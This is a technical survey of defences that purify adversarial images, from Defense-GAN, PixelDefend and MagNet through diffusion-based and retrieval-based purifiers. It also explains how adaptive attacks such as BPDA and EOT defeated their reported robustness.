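# Purifying adversarial images with diffusion models and manifold projection

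## Adversarial images, diffusion models and how defences are tested

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. Purification defences use a purifier, which alters the image before it reaches the model to remove whatever the attacker added. The model itself is unchanged. Early purifiers replaced each image with a similar one that a generative model could produce. Since 2022 the usual tool has been a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and researchers mainly disagree about how much protection remains when the attacker takes the purifier into account in designing the perturbation.

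### What the attacker may change

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, let $c(x)$ be the class that the classifier assigns to it, and let $y$ be the true class. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an altered image $x+\delta$ that satisfies

$$c(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

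The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the changes it allows depend on how $\delta$ is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value in the image move by up to 8 of its 256 levels. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, common budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. These budgets permit rather different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.7, far over the l2 budget, but an l2 attacker who changes only one value can move it by half its range.

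An adversarial patch follows a different rule, under which the attacker may set the pixels in one small region to any values but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimized a sticker over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. When they put it on a table next to a banana, the classifier went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". The sticker is easy to see, but many systems act on images that no person checks.

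### Purifiers and adversarial training

If $g$ is the purifier, the protected system computes $c(g(x))$ instead of $c(x)$. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the two standard reasons for doing this. The classifier needs no retraining, because the purifier is a separate model that can be placed in front of any classifier. The defender also does not need to know the attack in advance, because the purifier learns only from ordinary images.

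The main alternative, adversarial training, has neither property. Here the developer attacks the classifier while training it and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with an attacker inside and a trainer outside:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

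where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $L$ for its loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and later re-examinations by other groups put the figure at 47% and 44%, which is remarkably stable for this field. The price is a new, more expensive training run for every classifier, and protection mostly against the type of perturbation used in training. Purifiers promised to avoid both costs, though before diffusion models they trailed adversarial training badly whenever the attacker knew about them.

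### Why moving an image might remove the attack

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface (a manifold) of far fewer dimensions. Moving along this surface corresponds to changes such as turning the object or altering the light. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the surface's dimension $m$ from the distances between images and their nearest neighbours, using the fact that the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^m$. The estimates were 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10.

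The estimates rise as the method counts more neighbours, so they are better read as "dozens" than as exact figures. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial images generated from ten free numbers, and it estimated about ten dimensions. They still call the hypothesis controversial, and nobody can directly verify that a set of photographs is sampled from a smooth surface.

If this picture is roughly right, a perturbation chosen without regard to the surface will almost certainly move the image off it, because only a few dozen directions run along the surface and more than a hundred thousand lead away. The classifier had no training data in the region off the surface, which could explain why the attack works. Manifold projection would undo this by replacing the image with a nearby one on the surface, as represented by a learned model. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples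 in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several works that found adversarial examples off the manifold, and several defences based on that finding.

The evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold is mixed, however. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) reports that Gilmer and colleagues rejected the assumption that adversarial images come from a different distribution than legitimate ones. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) constructs adversarial examples that stay on an approximation of the manifold. Even a perfect projector would return such an image unchanged, so it would provide no defence.

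### Diffusion models, step by step

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that turns images into noise. The standard version, DDPM, comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Its forward process shrinks the image slightly at each step and adds a little Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,z .$$

Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, one can jump to any step at once. With $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the factors $1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$,

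$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

This might help against an attacker because the noise can be much larger than the attacker's changes while the broad shapes in the picture remain. After 100 steps, the original image still has a weight of 0.95, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Ho and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 is about 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker may make to any value. After all 1,000 steps, the image's weight is under 0.01, so almost nothing of it is left.

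Reversing the noising process requires the score, $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images noised to step $t$. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, so a neural network, the score model, estimates it. Each training example is a photograph with noise added by the formula above for a random step $t$. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ is trained to predict that noise, with the squared error $\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ as the loss. Dividing the predicted noise by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives an estimate of the score.

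Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps become infinitely small. Time $t$ then runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and the DDPM forward process becomes

$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw,$$

where $dw$ is an infinitesimal dose of random noise. By a theorem of Anderson's from 1982, this process has an exact reverse:

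$$dx=\big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x-\beta(t)\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w,$$

with time running from 1 down to 0. DDPM sampling is a step-by-step approximation of it. At each step the sampler subtracts a fraction of the guessed noise, rescales, and adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z .$$

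Diffusion purification adds noise to the suspect image up to a noise level $t^*$ between 0 and 1, then runs the reverse process from there, rather than from pure noise as an image generator does. The level $t^*$ must be high enough to drown out the perturbation but low enough to keep the object recognizable.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula by Xiao and colleagues that ties this back to projection. If the score model were perfect, the probability that purifying $x$ yields the image $\hat x$ would be proportional to

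$$p(\hat x)\cdot\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\bar\alpha\,\|\hat x-x\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\Big),$$

with $\bar\alpha$ taken at $t^*$. The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to the input, so diffusion purification amounts to a random, soft version of manifold projection. More noise loosens the second factor and lets the output drift further. The "if" matters a good deal, because the score model is itself a neural network, and an attacker can aim at it.

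DDPM sampling is slow, since the network has to run once per step and the steps cannot run in parallel. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a shortcut, DDIM, that works with the same trained network. It first uses the guessed noise to predict the finished image, $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and then noises that prediction back to the next level down:

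$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta+\sigma_t z .$$

DDIM does not have to move to the adjacent noise level at each step, so it can skip most of the steps, and it produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. With $\sigma_t=0$ it also adds no fresh noise, so a purifier built on it is random only in the first stage, when noise is added to the image.

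### How an attack searches

Attackers find perturbations in much the way that developers train networks, by following a gradient. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeats

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k,y))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget.

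One step can be worked out by hand for an invented image with two pixels, $x=(0.60,\,0.50)$, and a linear classifier that computes $s=3x_1-2x_2-0.7$ and outputs "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. Here $s=1.8-1.0-0.7=0.1$, so the classifier outputs "cat", which we assume is correct. The usual loss for a cat is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-1/(1+e^{s})=-0.475$, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is $-0.475\times(3,-2)=(-1.425,\,0.95)$. To increase the loss, the attacker follows the signs of the gradient, darkening the first pixel and brightening the second. Changing each pixel by 8/255, about 0.031, gives $(0.569,\,0.531)$ and a new score of $-0.057$, so the classifier now outputs "dog".

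The score fell by 0.157, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes, $0.031\times(3+2)$. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples mainly by this effect. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon mn$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel.

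For a linear classifier, a single step of this kind already produces the worst-case perturbation. A deep network's gradient changes from point to point, so PGD takes many small steps, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggested that gradient methods rarely miss a perturbation with a much higher loss.

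PGD can still fail for reasons such as a badly chosen step size or a loss so flat that its gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the last, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89% accuracy under one PGD version and 0% under the other.

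### When the gradient misleads

A purifier makes the attacker's search harder, sometimes without making the system safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative. It may be random, so the gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it may chain so many network evaluations that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation. Diffusion purification is random and chains many evaluations.

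Suppose that someone protects the two-pixel classifier with a purifier that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05. A rounded value does not change when its input moves a little, so the derivative is zero, and PGD never leaves the starting point. The system looks perfectly robust. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) gets round this by running the real purifier forwards and swapping in a simple stand-in for it when computing the gradient. Since a purifier's output resembles its input, the usual stand-in is the identity, $g(x)\approx x$:

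$$\nabla_x L(g(x),y)\ \approx\ \nabla_u L(u,y)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

In the example, this gives the same gradient as before and the same step to $(0.569,\,0.531)$. The purifier rounds that point to $(0.55,\,0.55)$, where the score is $-0.15$ and the answer is again "dog".

Attacks on random defences use EOT (expectation over transformation), which averages the gradient over several runs. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. AutoAttack uses 20 runs per step. Athalye and colleagues examined one defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and believed that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%. Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke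 six of these completely and one partially.

BPDA only approximates the gradient, so a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The full gradient, which is the derivative of the loss computed through every step of the purifier, is better if the attacker has the computing resources to use it. For a diffusion purifier, a naive implementation needs memory that grows with the number of denoising steps.

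### Scores, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system classifies correctly, and a purifier's drop in clean accuracy is the number of percentage points by which it lowers that share. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly, under a stated attack, budget and scoring rule. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, has a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 44% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. The scoring rule matters for random purifiers because the system may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so testing each image only once can overstate their robustness.

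The attacker's knowledge matters even more. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, though authors use the term "grey-box" loosely, as Athalye and colleagues point out. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works, designs the attack after the defence is complete, and optimizes it against the classifier and purifier together.

The rounding purifier shows how much the result can depend on whether the attacker knows about the defence. A grey-box attacker who works on the bare two-pixel classifier and stops as soon as the answer flips will move each pixel by about 0.021, to $(0.579,\,0.521)$. The purifier rounds this back to $(0.60,\,0.50)$, which removes the attack. An attacker who knows about the rounding moves each pixel slightly more than 0.025, still within the budget, and succeeds. The grey-box perturbation failed because it was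 fragile, and the attacker had no reason to make it more robust. A high grey-box score therefore shows only that the purifier disrupts perturbations that weren't designed to survive it, which JPEG compression can also do.

Even an honest attempt at an adaptive attack may be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed each defence had tried to evaluate it adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. AutoAttack runs automatically, without tuning to the defence, but Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

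## Defense-GAN and PixelDefend: projecting an image onto a generative model

Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, both from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, were the first purifiers built on generative models. They applied manifold projection almost literally, searching for a natural image near the input, though in quite different ways. Both reported high accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues included both among the nine defences they re-tested that year.

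### MagNet as a precursor

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Meng and Chen trained it only on ordinary images, to minimize $\|x-AE(x)\|_2^2$. The short code limits what the network can reproduce, so its outputs form a rough learned version of the manifold. A detector rejects any image that the autoencoder reproduces badly, on the assumption that the image lies far from the manifold. A "reformer" replaces every other image $x$ with $AE(x)$ before classification.

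MagNet worked well against grey-box attackers. Its accuracy on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, stayed above 99% under nine of ten attacks. However, *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet did worse against perturbations with a small l1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all changes). Meng and Chen reported that attackers who knew the autoencoder's weights fooled it every time. To counter this, they trained several autoencoders and picked one at random, which raised accuracy from 0% to 80%.

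An attacker doesn't need to know which autoencoder the defender picked. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders, optimized each perturbation against all of them, and then tested it on a MagNet with 16 different ones. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, with perturbations 37% and 50% larger than an unprotected classifier required. They also broke APE-GAN, whose purifier is a network trained to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. The purifier amplified the attack, increasing the images' average l2 distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8.

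### Defense-GAN: a search through latent vectors

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$ (the latent vector) into an image, and a second network $D$, which scores how real an image looks. Samangouei and colleagues used the Wasserstein version, which trains the two against each other:

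$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

$D$ learns to give real images high scores and generated ones low scores, while $G$ learns to produce images that $D$ scores highly. After training, the images that $G$ can produce, one for each $z$, serve as the learned manifold.

A GAN has no encoder that would supply the right $z$ for a given image, so Defense-GAN has to search for it:

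1. Draw $R$ random latent vectors as starting points.
2. From each, take $L$ steps of gradient descent, $z\leftarrow z-\eta\nabla_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
3. Keep the vector $z^*$ whose image is closest to $x$, and classify $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

Defense-GAN assumes that a good generator can reproduce a clean image almost exactly but has no latent vector that produces adversarial noise, because its training data contained no such noise.

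The main experiments used $L=200$ steps and $R=10$ starts, which took about 0.7 seconds per image. Both settings strongly affect accuracy. With 100 steps, one MNIST classifier got 70% of clean images right from a single start and 99.7% from 20 starts. Clean accuracy kept improving up to 1,600 steps, the most that Samangouei and colleagues tried. Under attack, accuracy peaked at 93% around 400 steps and then fell to 91%, because a long search starts to reproduce at least part of the perturbation too.

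To test the defence, Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of it, including the random starting points, and computed gradients through all the descent steps. Two of their attacks were versions of FGSM, which takes a single full-size gradient step. The l-infinity budget was 0.3, which is large but usual for MNIST's black-and-white digits. The third was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and searches over many steps for a small perturbation that changes the label. Across four MNIST classifiers, accuracy stayed between 92% and 99%, compared with 2% to 33% without a defence. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, accuracy was 63% to 90% under FGSM. On the CelebA face photographs, where the task was to classify gender, it was 75% to 82% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

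Samangouei and colleagues thought gradient attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to apply the chain rule through every descent step. They pointed out that one classifier's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200. But accuracy would also rise if the gradient only became less useful with each step. The Carlini-Wagner result is more suspicious, because an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace a 3 with a 7, so an attack that works should bring accuracy down to zero. Athalye and colleagues concluded that differentiating through the descent loop had broken the gradients.

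### PixelDefend: one pixel value at a time

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from a model that can calculate how probable a given image is, which a GAN cannot. PixelCNN goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it (an "autoregressive" model). The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

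PixelDefend first tested whether adversarial images are improbable under this model. A test image's p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $T$ is the number of those that are no more probable than the test image. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as they should. Attacked images were systematically less probable. But images with random noise of the same size were also less probable, and a classifier with 92% clean accuracy still got 87% of them right, so low probability alone does not make an image adversarial.

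The purifier then tries to find the most probable image within a fixed radius of the input:

$$\max_{x'}\ p(x')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimizer mostly made images less probable, so PixelDefend uses a greedy method. It goes through the colour values once, in PixelCNN's order, computes the model's prediction for each from the values already purified, and chooses the most probable value within the radius. With a radius of 16 levels, a red value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. If PixelCNN gives 90 the highest probability, the algorithm chooses the most probable value within that range.

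The radius was 16 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on Fashion-MNIST, and one GPU purified about 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second. The defender wants a radius larger than the attacker's budget, but a very large one would turn every input into the same highly probable picture. An adaptive variant leaves an image alone if its probability is already above a threshold, though Song and colleagues set that threshold using knowledge of the attacks. Their CIFAR-10 results for one classifier, counting only the most damaging attack in each case, were:

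| Defence | Clean accuracy | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| PixelDefend | 85–88% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, plus adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

On Fashion-MNIST, PixelDefend alone raised the accuracy of the same type of classifier from 0% to 83% at a perturbation size of 8/255. These are grey-box scores, because the attacks targeted the classifier but not the purifier.

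Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system by writing the purifier out as one very deep network and running PGD through it. Running the attack on a hundred images took about ten hours, and the gradients vanished, so it returned the original images unchanged. They took this to suggest that perturbations against the combined system are hard to find, but said they looked forward to attacks from others.

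### The attacks that followed

Using BPDA alone, Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. They also placed PixelDefend in front of a network trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and found that the combination was no more robust than the network alone. This leaves little reason to trust the 70% in the last row of the table.

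Defense-GAN called for a different idea. If the purifier moves every image onto the generator's surface, the attacker can search on that surface from the beginning:

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets how much that counts. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. Athalye and colleagues started from the latent vector closest to the clean image and took 50,000 steps, which needed less than a minute per image. On MNIST the attack succeeded every time. The average l2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the unprotected classifier. Against these images, a perfect projector would have a robust accuracy of zero.

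Whether projection stops an attack depends on how far the attacker has to move the image along the surface. Suppose the surface is flat near the clean image, and a perturbation moves the image by 0.03 perpendicular to the surface and by 0.01 along it, a total length of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.01^2}\approx0.032$. The classifier's boundary crosses the surface 0.008 away from the clean image in the same direction. A perfect projection removes the perpendicular part, which cuts the distance from the original by about two thirds, to 0.01. But 0.01 is more than 0.008, so the classifier still gets the image wrong. An attacker who knows about the projection can skip the perpendicular part and succeed with a perturbation about a quarter as long. If the boundary were 0.05 away along the surface, projection would stop every perturbation of length 0.032.

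The images that would defeat a perfect projector did not defeat the real Defense-GAN. Its descent doesn't find the exact nearest point, so an image that starts on the surface comes back slightly displaced. In the example, an image returned to 0.007 instead of 0.010 would be on the correct side again. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the implementation with BPDA and reduced MNIST accuracy to 55%, using a large allowance for l2 changes of up to about 4.0. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the protection comes from the optimizer's mistakes and BPDA only approximates the gradient. A more accurate Defense-GAN would be easier to attack.

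*Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that adversarial images that a generative model produces from scratch may also defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

### Do perturbations really leave the surface?

Projection might still be useful if ordinary perturbations mostly point away from the surface and on-surface attacks need much larger changes. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, proposes a theory of why both should hold and reports measurements.

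The theory starts from the fact that classifiers are trained only on natural images, so training doesn't constrain their behavior off the image surface. In the early "clinging" phase of training, the boundary between two classes (cats and guacamole, in Shamir and colleagues' example) moves very close to the whole image surface. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary then bends slightly to one side of the surface around the cats and to the other side around the guacamole. This leaves the boundary a tiny distance from any image, in a direction perpendicular to the surface. That would explain why adversarial perturbations are so small and why they look like noise rather than like the other class. Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two- and three-dimensional toy data. For CIFAR-10 their evidence is indirect: the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in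 the first rounds of training and then stopped falling.

For the measurements, they used an autoencoder's outputs as the surface. They nudged each number in an image's code to find which directions run along the surface near that image, so that they could split PGD perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
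| Directions along the surface, out of all directions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Perturbation's total length divided by its length along the surface | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the effect on the classifier due to the part along the surface | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance an attack needs if it must follow the surface, relative to a free attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

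The perpendicular part of the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. When Shamir and colleagues prevented an attack from moving along the surface, it had to move only 1% to 3% farther than an unrestricted attack to succeed.

The row for random directions weakens the case for the theory. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the surface, and only on CIFAR-10 were the attacks' perturbations closer to perpendicular than chance would predict. The surface part's share of the effect is also close to chance. If a classifier were equally sensitive in every direction, a perturbation that followed its gradient would get about 2%, 4% and 2% of its effect from the surface part on the three datasets. Perturbations do leave the surface, but perhaps mainly because far more directions lead off it than along it, whether or not the boundary has dimples.

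The surface itself is also a problem, because it can lie far from the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance between a photograph and the autoencoder's version of it was 7.88, while the average perturbation had a length of about 0.3. The choice of surface seems to matter too. On MNIST, an attack restricted to this autoencoder's surface had to go 3.6 times as far as an unrestricted attack, but Athalye and colleagues needed only 1.46 times the distance on their GAN's surface. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the classifiers and search methods differed. Still, any estimate of how much projection helps needs to specify the model that does the projecting.

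Perturbations along the surface change the image in ways a person can make sense of. One meant to turn an 8 into a 2 darkened parts of the digit's two loops, and one meant to turn a plane into a bird recoloured the plane and shortened its wings. Shamir and colleagues cite work by Stutz and colleagues that treats such cases as ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes like those a classifier already makes on new images. On that view, even an ideal purifier leaves all of the classifier's ordinary mistakes in place, and an attacker can search for them.

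### Separate classes and connected generators

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, found a flaw in the learned surface that does not depend on the classifier. Suppose that natural images of different classes form separate pieces, so that no path of natural images leads from a truck to a frog. A GAN usually draws its latent vectors from a single Gaussian distribution, which covers a connected region. Because the generator is a continuous function, its outputs also form a connected set. If it produces both trucks and frogs, it must also produce images in between that are neither.

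Real data are noisy, so Jang and colleagues state this in terms of density. For a density $p$, let $L_\lambda=\{x: p(x)\ge\lambda\}$ be the set of images whose density is at least $\lambda$. They prove that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, there is a threshold $\lambda^*$ such that $L_{\lambda^*}$ contains all the noise-free data and none of its connected pieces contains more than one class. If the data have $n_X$ separate pieces and a continuous generator's latent distribution is a mixture of $n_Z<n_X$ Gaussians, the generator's set at $\lambda^*$ has the wrong number of pieces. Some image then has a density of at least $\lambda^*$ under the generator but less than $\lambda^*$ under the data distribution, and a projection can end there.

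They saw this happen in two-dimensional toy data (interlocking half-moons, spirals and concentric circles). Some searches ended on a bridge. Others started on the wrong class's piece and got stuck there, which may partly explain why Defense-GAN depends so heavily on its number of random starts. On the half-moons, Jang and colleagues pushed points 0.2 away from the curves and measured how far each point was from its original position after projection. The average was 0.65, so projection left points farther from their original positions, on average, than the attack had.

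They propose giving the latent distribution one Gaussian per class, training each on its own class, and starting a search from each. This cut the average error to 0.15 on the half-moons, and to less than 30% of its previous value on all three datasets. They did not test the method on images. The method also assumes that each class is a single piece well separated from the others, which is plausible for trucks and frogs but less so for handwritten 4s and 9s. Even a surface with the right number of pieces can contain images the classifier gets wrong.

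### Other remedies

Ilyas and colleagues developed a nearly identical defence at about the same time as Defense-GAN. They found the same weakness to on-surface attacks and added adversarial training in response. Athalye and colleagues mentioned the adversarially trained version but did not test it. Others hoped for a generative model that follows the manifold more closely, and people later argued for diffusion models on these grounds.

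Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, did not try to model the whole manifold. They argue that earlier defences failed because no generative model of the time could capture it completely, and because the classifier behind the purifier was often as fragile as before. They exempt one system, by Schott and colleagues, which trains a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model assigns the image the highest probability. It kept 78% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Jang and colleagues recommend a similar separation by class, but Schott's system replaces the classifier instead of protecting it.

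Nandy and colleagues' own system, RBF-CNN, learns a small set of typical 3-by-3-pixel patches from clean images (24 for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10). It then rebuilds each patch of the input as a weighted average of the typical ones, giving the most similar ones the most weight. A tiny perturbation barely changes the weights or the rebuilt patch. Unlike a pure purifier, the system also needs a classifier trained on rebuilt images, and the stronger version adds some adversarial noise during training. That version kept 88% accuracy on MNIST with perturbations of size 0.3 and 46% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 0.031, about the same as the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it took roughly a seventh of the training time.

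These numbers come from the system's own developers, who also tested an adaptive attack that combined BPDA with EOT over 50 random runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under this attack and 46% under a Carlini-Wagner attack that ignored the randomness. An attack that accounts for the randomness should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the adaptive attack could probably have been stronger, and the true robustness may be lower than 46%.

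## Projection by image retrieval, local reconstruction and learned compression

Later defences still aim to project the input but no longer search a generator's latent space. Some retrieve real photographs similar to the input, some repair each pixel from its surroundings, and some compress and decompress the image.

### Looking up similar photographs

*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) uses a collection of photographs to approximate the manifold. The largest database held 50 billion images from a social media site. Unlike a GAN, a lookup can only return images that people have posted.

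Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two images show similar things, so the search compares features, which are activations from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. One late layer produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 values. Averaging each map and then applying principal component analysis leaves 256 numbers per image. The system finds the 50 database images with the closest features, looks up the class probabilities that the classifier computed for them in advance, and bases its prediction on the average of those probabilities alone.

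Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, and the classifier's probabilities for them are spread over many classes. The best weighting scheme gives such neighbours little influence:

$$w=\sum_{m=2}^{21}(\hat s_1-\hat s_m)^3,$$

where $\hat s_1,\hat s_2,\dots$ are a neighbour's class probabilities in descending order. If there were only three classes, a neighbour with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% would get about 600 times the weight of one with 40%, 30% and 30%.

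Dubey and colleagues tested this with ten-step PGD attacks whose perturbations had an l2 norm equal to 6% of the image's. The grey-box attacker computed perturbations on the ResNet-50 itself, and the black-box attacker computed them on the smaller ResNet-18.

| Database | Clean accuracy | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 4% | 5% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 68% | 43% | 49% |
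| 1 billion images with hashtags matching ImageNet classes | 68% | 46% | 59% |
| ImageNet's 1.3 million training images | 47% | 29% | 31% |

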